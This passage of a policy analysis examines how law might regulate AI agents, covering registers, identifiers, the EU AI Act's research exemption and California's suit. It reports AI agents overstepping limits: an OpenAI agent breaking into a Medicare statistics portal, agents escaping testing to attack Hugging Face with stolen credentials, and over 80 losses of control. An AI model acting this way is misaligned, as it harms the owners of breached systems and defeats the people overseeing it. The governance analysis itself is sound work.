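Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the Australian case, drawing on documents tabled in parliament. An internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending on 19 June. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

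The published accounts mention no other agents, so communication between agents probably played no part. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and it could reach a real government server through the internet. The portal also had a security flaw that let the agent in without an account. Nobody has published a test that separates the effect of the model from the effect of the missing safeguards. But the purpose of the work would have given little warning, because researching medical spending sounds about as risky as paying invoices.

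OpenAI recorded the breach internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of past training and evaluation runs. It notified Services Australia 29 days later, in an email that arrived at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September in an inbox for tips from the public. Staff first saw the email the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email. The first 54 days look like a failure to detect the breach, but the 29-day delay in reporting it is harder to excuse. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure.

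Australia had no dedicated AI law that required OpenAI to report the breach. Its data breach scheme places duties on organisations that hold personal information, which would have been Services Australia. No such information seems to have leaked. The 72-hour deadline in the American FRONTIER Act might have covered the incident had it been in force, but the report would have gone to the US government rather than Australia's.

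A register entry would have been even less useful than in the Hugging Face case, because Services Australia didn't know anything had happened. OpenAI needed an emergency number for reaching the government, or at least a government inbox that somebody read at night, so the emergency number for reaching the developer in the 2024 proposal wouldn't have helped.

### The exemption for research and testing

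Article 2(8) of the EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development of AI systems and models before they go on the market. On a plain reading, this exemption and the similar exception in the definition of a general-purpose model cover the research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. The exemption makes sense for experiments that stay in the laboratory, since developers can't document and assess every prototype as if they were selling it.

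Several arguments support applying the Act anyway. The simplest is that GPT-5.6 Sol was already a public product, so its provider had a duty under Article 55 to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from a model's development. OpenAI could reply that it was testing Sol with the safeguards off, in a configuration no customer could buy, but Chapter V attaches duties to the model rather than to a configuration of it.

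A second argument depends on how OpenAI made the research model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, before and after release. If the research model came from the same run as a model on the European market, it might not count as a separate, unreleased model. OpenAI redacted some details of the research model's training from Wijk and colleagues' report, but the AI Office can demand them.

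The exemption also excludes "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary test of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check compliance. An agent's accidental escape onto the open internet doesn't fit that definition well. The Medicare agent fits slightly better if OpenAI deliberately gave it internet access.

The argument about Sol seems the strongest, although Sol accounted for only a small part of the attack. If the argument is right, OpenAI would have had to report to the AI Office by 25 July. It has signed the Code of Practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, and it learned of its models' role on 20 July. Its public statement of 21 July doesn't replace that report.

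The Commission has not publicly settled the question, but the formal investigations it was reportedly preparing in early December could. Both OpenAI breaches happened before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, so OpenAI may also dispute whether the Commission can fine it for them. Even if the exemption applies, Article 2(8) requires testing to comply with other EU law, such as data protection rules.

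### California's suit

American state officials used their general powers. In August Alabama issued a subpoena, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), and 15 states jointly demanded answers. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes an experimental model that OpenAI "released" in July. OpenAI had not released the model, and a register that included internal models could have made that clear.

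California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. That second claim concerns a configuration and how the company ran it, so Bonta doesn't need to show that the model exceeded a compute threshold or that OpenAI had released it.

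OpenAI calls the incident the result of a rare and unexpected combination of events. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Pusateri also pointed to OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards, and promised to keep working with Bonta's office.

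Some of OpenAI's evidence helps California. On 27 June, staff linked agents' misuse of the package service to the same test and let it continue, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. In OpenAI's favour, it fixed the flaws it knew about before resuming the tests, and the agents then found others that nobody knew about. A court could reasonably conclude that another escape was foreseeable but a coordinated attack by 700 agents was not.

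The suit is also about access to information. OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Many of the other 53 or more may have been minor, but outsiders can't check. The complaint accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide detailed information about all of them and of answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. No court has yet tested these allegations.

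California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be only $400,000, but it could be far higher if the court counted misled customers instead. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

Some observers would prefer compulsory investigations to lawsuits. A reader of the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticised OpenAI's restrictive terms for the investigators. The reader proposed that the law should force AI companies to give investigators of sufficiently severe incidents access comparable to what the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash.

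### OpenClaw

OpenAI ran the agents in the first two cases, so officials at least knew whom to ask. OpenClaw's users put together the configuration themselves, often without knowing much about security. They install the software and connect it to a model of their choice and to their files, email and other accounts.

On 5 February 2026, the Chinese industry ministry's platform for software vulnerabilities warned that default or careless settings left some OpenClaw installations open to attacks and data leaks. In March CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, added that the agent had extensive permissions and weak default security. It warned that OpenClaw could misunderstand an instruction and delete important emails, or install a malicious plug-in. These were warnings about risks rather than investigations of particular incidents, so they are weaker evidence of harm than the OpenAI cases.

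The warnings dealt mainly with permissions, tools and settings. Better models might misread fewer instructions, but an installation that anyone on the internet could reach would still be exposed. If the user had chosen a filed Chinese model, its register entry would have identified the model's provider, which had no control over these settings.

Since 2021, Chinese law has required suppliers of network products to tell the industry ministry within two days about security flaws they discover in their products. Since November 2025, it has also required organisations that run networks to report serious cybersecurity incidents, usually within four hours. A company whose OpenClaw agent leaked its customer database might have to report the leak, whichever model the agent used. A person whose agent deleted a year of their personal email would not have to report it, and there would be no obvious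 authority to tell.

Officials also had no list of installations, and a recall order to a single company couldn't have reached them all. The ministry instead advised organisations and users to check their agents' permissions, protect their credentials and close unnecessary access from the internet.

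## Proposals for where duties should attach

China's industry ministry only advised OpenClaw's users, but a binding rule has to specify who must act. Researchers have proposed four main candidates: the model's developer, whoever builds or uses the finished system, the large AI developer as a company, and the person accountable for a particular registered agent.

A laboratory knows what data it used to train a model and the results of its tests, but only the user of an invoice agent knows that a manager has raised the agent's payment limit.

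### The model

The registry proposals of 2023 and 2024 and Chapter V of the EU's AI Act put duties on the model's developer. One practical advantage is that there are few such developers. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan, who prefer a different target, count only five to ten American companies at the frontier. By comparison, a single small firm could assemble 40,960 agent configurations from a handful of models, scaffolds and tools.

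Caputo (2025) sets out further reasons to place duties on companies that train large models. Large training runs need so many resources that officials can see which companies are preparing them. Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the size of its training run, roughly predict how capable the result will be. Regulators can concentrate on a few big companies that can afford the paperwork and leave users alone.

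Some faults are also easier to find in the model than in the many agents built on it. Hadfield mentions an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a public model on insecure computer code, and it also began advising people who were unhappy with their spouse to hire a hitman. A firm testing its invoice agent is unlikely to ask it about marriage, but a laboratory that tests models all year might. The experiment also counts against the EU's one-third rule for modified models, because it shows that fine-tuning on a narrow subject can change a model's behaviour on unrelated ones.

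A model registry could require more information about use than the 2024 form did. McKernon and colleagues describe the EU's REACH regulation, under which suppliers register any chemical they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. This threshold, like one set in FLOP, measures quantity rather than danger, but suppliers must also report uses and safety data. Developers could similarly list the tools and kinds of agent that each model supports.

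Ball and Ramakrishnan object that training compute has become a weaker sign of what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Its performance improves with the computing power used while it answers, which a training-compute threshold does not count. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet California's SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

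They also list questions that lawmakers must settle before anyone can calculate the total. One is whether the computation for running a model counts as training when the model keeps learning while customers use it. If it does, the threshold will cover a great many models, but if it doesn't, a model could learn a lot without its total changing. Another question arises if a covered model helps its developer discover a more efficient design, and the developer then uses that design to train a powerful model that stays below the threshold. The law would have to specify whether the second model is also covered.

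Supporters can answer part of this. The European Commission's guidelines already explain how to count synthetic data and failed experiments, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. Hadfield expects any threshold to change and wants a register partly so that officials find out when smaller models start to matter. But even a perfect threshold would leave the duties with a laboratory that does not see the invoice agent's payment limit.

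### The deployed system

A regulator could instead put duties on the companies that build and use the finished system, and base those duties on what the system is allowed to do. These companies know which tools they have connected, who approves payments and how large the payments can be. The EU's high-risk rules apply to finished systems but classify them mainly by purpose.

In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) classify agents by their powers. Two of them work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. They wrote their framework as a guide for organisations, but lawmakers could borrow the method. The framework lists 13 capabilities, including running code, publishing official statements and making business transactions. An organisation identifies its agent's capabilities, components and design features, and works out how each could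 cause harm. The agent might perform badly, an outsider might manipulate it, or a tool might malfunction. The organisation then chooses controls for each risk.

Khoo and colleagues thought separate rules for each tool would be too granular. Several search tools do much the same thing, while a single connection to GitHub, a site for sharing code, lets an agent read and change a project. Rules for individual tools would also go out of date quickly. A rule about business transactions would cover the invoice agent whichever payment service it used.

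Khoo and colleagues define a capability as something an agent can do autonomously, so the invoice agent arguably gains the capability to make business transactions only when it can pay without approval. Raising its payment limit from €5,000 to €50,000 adds no capability. The framework covers access controls separately, as part of a system's design, and a law that used this method would still have to specify amounts there.

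Ball and Ramakrishnan think rules based on use can be even more burdensome than rules for models. Companies that face more paperwork may adopt less AI, which also hurts model developers. Khoo and colleagues would address this by giving riskier systems more scrutiny and the others less. Under such a rule, the version of the invoice agent that only drafts payments would need few controls.

Two other problems are harder to solve this way. The people who know about an agent's parts often work for different companies, which *Regulating AI Agents* describes as the "many-hands problem". And a record of an agent's permissions is reliable only to the extent that the software enforces them, as OpenAI found in July.

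### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore has chosen guidance over law. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority launched a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. The framework builds on general AI guidance from 2020, according to the government's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) calls it the world's first framework specifically for agents. The framework advises organisations to assess and limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls and enable end users to act responsibly.

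Compliance with Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The framework covers both agents that companies build in-house and those they buy. It would therefore apply to a firm that uses the invoice agent only for its own bills, whereas China's filing rules exempt such a firm.

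The authority issued an updated version on 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Few legislatures could have amended a law within four months. But a firm could ignore the framework and raise its payment limit to €50,000 without penalty. If a payment then went missing, the victim might cite the framework in court as evidence of what a careful firm would have done.

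### The large developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the biggest AI developers as companies. The law might cover any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research and development or on computing power. American law already regulates financial firms and insurers as companies, partly because their products change quickly. Ball co-wrote the proposal before joining the White House's science and technology office.

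The duties would cover the company's conduct as a whole. That includes matters that aren't properties of any model, such as how the company handles secret algorithms and whether it would notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems.

The proposal also applies to internal use, which is its biggest advantage for regulating agents. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model, and lawyers still dispute whether the EU's AI Act covers tests of such models. That dispute would matter much less under a company-based law, because OpenAI's duties would not depend on whether the model was a product or an experiment.

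But such a law would not cover the ten-person firm that sells the invoice agent, or a person running OpenClaw at home. It could also miss a small company that builds something dangerous cheaply, for example by fine-tuning a larger developer's published weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that they are addressing only the new risks of the most advanced systems, which cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce. They accept that other rules, including rules on models and uses, have a role. This is a fair answer for each year's most advanced systems, but the cost of matching the previous year's keeps falling.

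Lawmakers would also have to define spending. A laboratory might use the same chips for research one month and for customers the next, and lawmakers would have to decide how much of the chips' cost to count. Accountants and tax authorities have longer experience with such questions than anyone has with counting FLOP.

### Identifiers for agents

Hadfield argues that highly autonomous agents will need "public, durable, and traceable identification", as companies do. A company doing business in an American state must register the name and address of someone who accepts legal papers for it, so a person it has harmed can sue without first finding its owners. A supplier with a claim against the invoice agent's user could look up the user in the same way.

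Registration would also give officials a sanction. If businesses had to check agents' registrations, as in the proposal for models, officials could shut one agent out of the market without stopping the others built on the same model.

For this to work, an agent needs a way to identify itself when another party asks. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes an "agent identifier", a label that the deployer attaches to some of the agent's outputs. The identifier can link an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer, and an "agent card" can add more information. Governments could also use identifiers to estimate how many agents work in high-risk settings, a figure that existing registers and surveys don't provide.

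*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, just as each Boeing 747 has its own. It argues that IDs are most justified when a system can have a large effect, for example by making payments or contacting people, both of which the invoice agent does.

A model's name can't replace such an ID. An attribute identifies agents only if no two agents share it, and two agents built on the same model release have the same version tag and the same hash, a short code computed from the model's weights. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) calls such attributes "partial identifiers". With a model register, an investigator could narrow the search to agents built on one model but couldn't pick out the one that sent the payment.

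Identifiers can also be local or global, as *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) explains. A local identifier distinguishes agents within one organisation, while a global one lets outsiders refer to an agent from anywhere on the internet. The invoice firm could keep its own job numbers and link them to a global identifier that suppliers and banks recognise.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares an agent's ID to the number an operating system gives each running program, which makes it possible to restrict one program without affecting the others. The paper also acknowledges that attackers could steal IDs or use them to target particular agents and their users, and that a website serving both people and agents would find it hard to demand an ID from every visitor.

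### What an entry could contain

An identifier's usefulness depends on the record it points to. Zhang and colleagues have designed a standard record for the scaffold, called a Harness Card. It covers the agent's environment, tools, context, rules for retrying and stopping, logs, output checks, and governance. Context includes persistent memory. Governance includes permissions, limits on side effects, the handling of secrets such as passwords, and the points at which a person must approve an action.

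Zhang and colleagues want researchers to publish the card with their test results so that readers can tell whether a better score comes from the model or the scaffold. Short answers can serve that purpose. In their example, the permission field contains only "Allowlist-oriented tool governance", which means roughly that the agent may use only approved tools. That is enough detail for a coding test in an isolated environment, but an investigator looking for a lost payment would need the list of approved tools and the payment limit.

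Combining the card with Hadfield's and Khoo and colleagues' ideas could give an entry like this for the invoice agent:

| Field | Possible entry | Change that requires an update |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible person | The customer, with an address for legal papers; the firm as supplier | A new operator or supplier |
| Model | Developer, name, exact version and any fine-tuning | A new version or more training |
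| Actions and tools | Reads email and invoices; pays through one payment service | A new kind of action, or a new way to take an existing one |
| Permission limits | Up to €5,000 per payment without approval | Any increase, with the name of the person who made it |
| Memory | Suppliers' names, account numbers and past payments, kept for one year | A new type of data, or access for another agent |
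| Shutdown contact | Someone on call day and night who can block the agent's access to the bank | A new contact |

Each of the firm's four changes to its agent would require an update, including the three that clearly required no new AI filing in any of the three places.

No single company could complete the entry, because the firm knows the model and the tools, while each customer sets its own limit and chooses who is on call. The firm could file one entry for the product, and each customer could add its limit and on-call contact. Many entries would soon be wrong if someone had to report every settings change by hand, so the scaffold should send the updates automatically. It must already have the limit in order to enforce it.

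*How to Count AIs*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, goes further and proposes using the register to enforce permissions. An entry might state that an agent can commit its owner to at most $10,000, in one market, until a certain date. The agent would sign each transaction with a secret digital key, and the other party's software would check the signature and the limit against the register in a fraction of a second. A transaction over the limit would fail, as it would with a credit card. Web browsers already make similar checks billions of times a day to confirm that websites are genuine.

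Such a check would block payment of a forged €50,000 invoice even if the agent's own scaffold allowed it. The €4,800 payment to a fraudster would still go through because it was within the limit. A public limit might encourage such fraud, since criminals could send invoices just below it. A safer register would keep the limit confidential and disclose only whether a particular payment was allowed.

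### One agent or 40,000

Suppose the invoice firm has 200 customers. Each customer's agent handles 50 invoices a day and, for each one, starts a new instance and three sub-agents:

200 × 50 × 4 = 40,000

Depending on what the law counts, the firm has one product, 200 deployed agents or 40,000 new agents every day.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib identify six reasons counting agents is hard. An agent can split into a swarm, and agents built on different companies' models can work together as one. A developer can gradually replace an agent's model, instructions and memory until nothing of the original is left. Some instances last seconds and others years. Anyone can copy an agent, with or without its memory. Outsiders can't read an agent's goals from its weights, so two instances that behave alike may have different goals. The OpenAI agents that found one another on a message board illustrate the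 problem.

The right way to count AI agents depends on the purpose. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib distinguish "thin" identity, which ties each action to a responsible person, from "thick" identity, which picks out the agents themselves as separate units with stable goals.

Thin identity is enough to trace a lost payment and makes the 40,000 instances manageable. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes giving every clone and sub-agent its own identifier, with a verifiable link to the parent in each sub-agent's identifier. Software could issue these identifiers automatically, so only the 200 deployed agents would need public entries. A copy would need a new entry if it had a different responsible person or different limits. A routine daily update wouldn't create a new agent, but the register would have to keep old versions of each entry, because an investigator would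 need the version that applied on the day of the payment.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib don't think thin identity will be enough. They argue that users can't foresee or watch everything a long-running agent does, so the law should deter the agent directly, for example by seizing resources it needs for its goals. This works only if the penalty falls on the right agent. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. If courts always blame Anna for what Betty does and Betty doesn't care about her sister, no punishment will change Betty's behaviour. If both twins are content as long as one of them gets away with it, the courts have to punish both.

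One proposal is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that AI agents run and identifiable people own. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued, and each of its actions would need a digital certificate. The agents in charge would choose their partners carefully, because sharing control with agents that had other goals could lose the company's money. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money, and those that survived would eventually each act like a single agent, so nobody would have to count the instances inside.

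The thin part of this plan is more convincing because it mostly needs ownership records and certificates. The thick part assumes that agents can't accomplish much without resources they hold lawfully. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials in July, so the threat of losing their own money might not have deterred them. An A-corp with poor internal controls could also do a lot of harm before it went bankrupt.

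### Open weights, privacy and small firms

Open-weight models are a problem for any scheme that relies on the model to identify itself. A laboratory can train a model to present its credentials, but people who download the weights can remove such training. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib cite a case in which members of the public removed most of the safeguards from a model OpenAI had released. They would instead require the party dealing with an agent to check that it is registered. A bank that rejects payment orders from unregistered agents doesn't need to know which model an agent uses.

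Hadfield leaves open whether businesses that only download a model for internal use should have to check its registration, because the answer depends on how risky such models turn out to be.

Agents could evade checks by the other party because people wouldn't need credentials. An agent with its user's password could pose as the user, and some products already look like an ordinary browser to websites. Heavy penalties might keep companies from selling agents that hide what they are, but would be less likely to deter a criminal who runs one at home.

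Identifiers also threaten privacy. If an agent used the same one everywhere, companies could combine its purchases, bookings and messages into a profile of its user. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose a system modeled on credit cards, where the shop learns that a card is valid and the bank reveals the cardholder only if the law requires it. This is hard to reconcile with their demand for public records of who owns each A-corp. A person whose agent buys medicine might reasonably want to keep their identity from both the pharmacy and the public.

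Filing an entry might cost a small firm little, but checking other people's agents could cost more. Under the full plan, every business would have to verify the agents it deals with and might share liability if it didn't. A plumber who received a payment query from the invoice agent would need software to verify the agent. The lighter version covers only high-risk areas such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure, just as banks have to check their customers' identities more thoroughly than coffee shops do. The customer's bank could then make the most important check of the invoice agent on everyone's behalf.

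Making all of this voluntary would be even cheaper, but Arbel, Goldstein and Salib doubt it would work, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to ask for credentials first, and some businesses would rather not know who they are dealing with.

### Measuring agency itself

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring how agent-like a system is separately from how capable it is. The three proposed dimensions are how rigidly the system sticks to its preferences, how far it proceeds without asking, and how persistently it pursues a goal after setbacks.

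Their method uses a model's activations, the numbers that pass through its layers as it works. Researchers would train simple statistical tools, called probes, to read each dimension from these numbers. Software could then turn a dimension up or down by changing the activations at selected layers:

*h* ← *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is the activations at one layer, *v* is the direction in which they change as the trait grows stronger, and *α* sets the size of the correction. The software adjusts *α* until the probe's reading reaches a target between −1 and 1. Regulators could require such readings before release, ban systems whose readings exceed a limit, and set a lower limit for sensitive sectors. Insurers could charge more for systems with high readings.

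Other researchers have used similar probes to read and change a chatbot's internal estimate of its user's age or education. Boddy and Joseph have not yet shown that probes work for agency, and they acknowledge that their approach needs testing across different agents.

A persistence reading might have been a useful warning about the research model in OpenAI's July test, but it would be less useful for the invoice agent. A scaffold can make a hesitant model persistent by restarting it after every failure, and an agent with a low reading can still pay a forged invoice. The invoice firm also couldn't take the reading itself, because laboratories don't normally provide activations through an API.

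### What governments have tried

| Target | Closest attempt | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | EU rules for general-purpose models; content tests in Chinese filing | In force |
| Deployed system | EU high-risk rules; Singapore's framework | Due from December 2027; voluntary |
| Large developer | Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois; the FRONTIER Act | In force in California, from 2027 in the other two; bill |
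| Agent | China's planned registration platforms | Not yet working |
| Measured agency | No known attempt | Untested idea |

The laws aimed at large developers only partly follow Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, because they still apply a compute threshold first. A company that spent billions but kept each training run below 10²⁶ FLOP would fall outside all three state laws and the federal bill.

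ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, describes the Trump administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If that is accurate, the administration is running something close to a licensing system, although the president's June order set up only a voluntary scheme.

Registers of agents are the least tested of these proposals. The nearest legal precedents that Arbel, Goldstein and Salib cite are laws in Wyoming and Tennessee that recognise organisations governed by software. Those laws grew out of cryptocurrency projects, which are often designed to keep their participants anonymous. Lawmakers who based an agent register on these laws would therefore have to add a requirement to name the owners.
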